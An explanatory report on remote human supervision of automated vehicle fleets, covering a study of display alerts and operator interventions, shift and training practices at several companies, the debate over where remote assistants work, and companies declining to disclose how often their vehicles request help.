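Some planned services would have people watch vehicles continuously instead of waiting for requests. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested how a display affects people doing this job. At Coventry University, 24 participants watched videos from simulated fleets of 3, 5, 7 and 9 automated vehicles, spending 15 minutes on each fleet. They had to spot any stuck vehicle and assign it to another operator, but did not have to drive or advise it themselves.

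Each vehicle's video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary and a message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". A coloured border was green when the vehicle was moving and red when it might be stuck. The border normally turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill to show that the vehicle predicted a temporary stop.

In each trial, the researchers left out the amber alert for the last stop of one vehicle. For each participant, half of these stops were designed to prompt an intervention, such as a vehicle staying put after the light had turned green, and half were ordinary delays. People intervened more often without the alert, both in the ordinary delays (p = .002) and in the situations designed to prompt an intervention (p = .004). The researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

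The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but it also prevented some that were probably needed. It made people more willing to wait without making them better at judging when to intervene. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. More patience helps when a car is waiting for a passenger to load a suitcase, but it could be fatal when a car is stuck on a level crossing.

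The result also has a simpler explanation. When the researchers removed the alert, the border stayed green, which participants had learned meant the vehicle was moving, but the timer next to it showed that the vehicle had stopped. A vehicle that seems not to have detected its own stop looks faulty, and calling for help is a sensible response. The experiment shows that people react to a missing or contradictory signal, but not how they would have acted with a display that never had an amber alert. These stops also came last in each trial, when people may have been tired or impatient.

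People intervened more often the longer a vehicle stood still (correlation 0.83). Stops for passengers getting in or out, which averaged 45 seconds, accounted for 54% of all unnecessary interventions. Several participants suggested showing what the passengers were doing, which would probably help more than adding another colour.

People mostly did what the vehicle's message suggested. They intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. Following the messages works well if they are right, but automation bias could lead people to ignore a stuck vehicle that reports no problem.

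The 94% figure also shows why continuous watching is hard to extend to a large fleet. If a person watched 43 cars that each stopped 20 times an hour, and stepped in at 6% of those stops, they would intervene about 52 times an hour, mostly unnecessarily. Waymo avoids this by having its cars initiate contact, but a car that doesn't detect its own problem may then get no help.

Experience may reduce unnecessary interventions. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. However, only five participants counted as experienced, and the robot was not delaying anyone. In traffic, how long an operator should wait before intervening also depends on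 who is held up behind the vehicle.

### Location, training and hours

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026, according to Senator Markey's office. Some narrower rules apply. Zoox's letter refers to California's training requirements for remote staff and to the conditions of the company's NHTSA exemption, which allow remote guidance and require training and reporting. NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes, but that would not cover a case like the one in Austin, where nothing was hit.

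Hans and Walter explain that Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles call the remote operator a "technical supervisor", who is responsible for compliance with traffic law but does not have to watch the vehicles all the time. Much of the other guidance for remote operation is voluntary. The industry's AVSC published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023, and Waymo had the inspection company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against it in 2025.

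Without common rules, companies make very different choices. The hours and checks in this table come from the companies' letters.

| Company | Shifts and breaks | Training and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, with lunch and other breaks | Coursework, shadowing and assisted practice |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked | Simulations, then supervised work with vehicles off and on public roads |
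| Motional | Not given | About 60 days of training |
| Tesla | About 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch | Classroom and driving training, then tests by a team lead |
| Waymo | About 9 hours from start to finish | A certificate for each type of request, renewed every six months |

Twelve hours is a long time for a remote operator to stay ready for a question that may need a careful answer within seconds. Aurora's staff can report fatigue without penalty, but people are poor judges of their own tiredness. Since the companies log every session, regulators could compare error rates in the first and last hours of a shift before setting a limit on shift length.

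The location of remote assistants has caused the most public argument. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office objects that a Philippine licence is no substitute for passing a US test, and also sees risks to privacy and cybersecurity. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in local road rules and gives the most complex cases to its American team. The newsletter Changing Lanes agrees that location matters, because oversight is harder across a border, but considers attacking remote assistance itself a mistake.

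In the Austin case, the wrong answer came from Michigan, which suggests that location is not the main problem. An exam on the questions cars send would be a better safeguard than a general driving licence, wherever the assistant works. A US licence would still make it easier for American authorities to check a person's record and hold someone responsible.

### The request rates that companies withhold

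Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help and how often a person's input changes what the vehicle does. All seven refused to give a rate. Markey has called on NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation, according to a statement from his office.

Waymo considers the raw number of requests "not material" to how well its cars perform, because the cars resolve most requests themselves, and it regards the figures as trade secrets. May Mobility adds that companies count requests differently, so comparisons could mislead.

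Outsiders have tried to estimate from other evidence how often vehicles get remote help. The February letter from Markey's office cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly stepped in about 30 times a day, while Waymo reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. The two numbers may not conflict, because California's disengagement reports cover tests in which the automation switches off or a test driver takes over, and a vehicle can send a question to an assistant without either happening.

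With 70 people on duty around the clock, Waymo's remote staff work 11,760 hours a week. If they did nothing but answer 30-second requests, they could handle at most about 1.4 million a week, or 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. If each request took 10 seconds, they could handle over 10 per trip. The actual rate could be a small fraction of either figure, so the number of staff is weak evidence of how much the cars depend on them.

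Waymo has a point that the raw rate of requests can mislead. A car that asks for help with every bus it is unsure about may be safer than one that never asks, yet it would rank worse on requests alone. That is a reason to publish the rate with other figures rather than withhold it. The most useful would be the share of answers that changed what the car did, which would show how much the cars rely on people; the share that turned out to be wrong, which would show whether cases like Austin are rare; and the longest waits on the busiest days, which would show whether the company could cope with another power cut.

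Companies could deal with May Mobility's objection by using a common definition of a request, and could give commercially sensitive details to regulators in confidence. Waymo already collects the basic numbers, because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.
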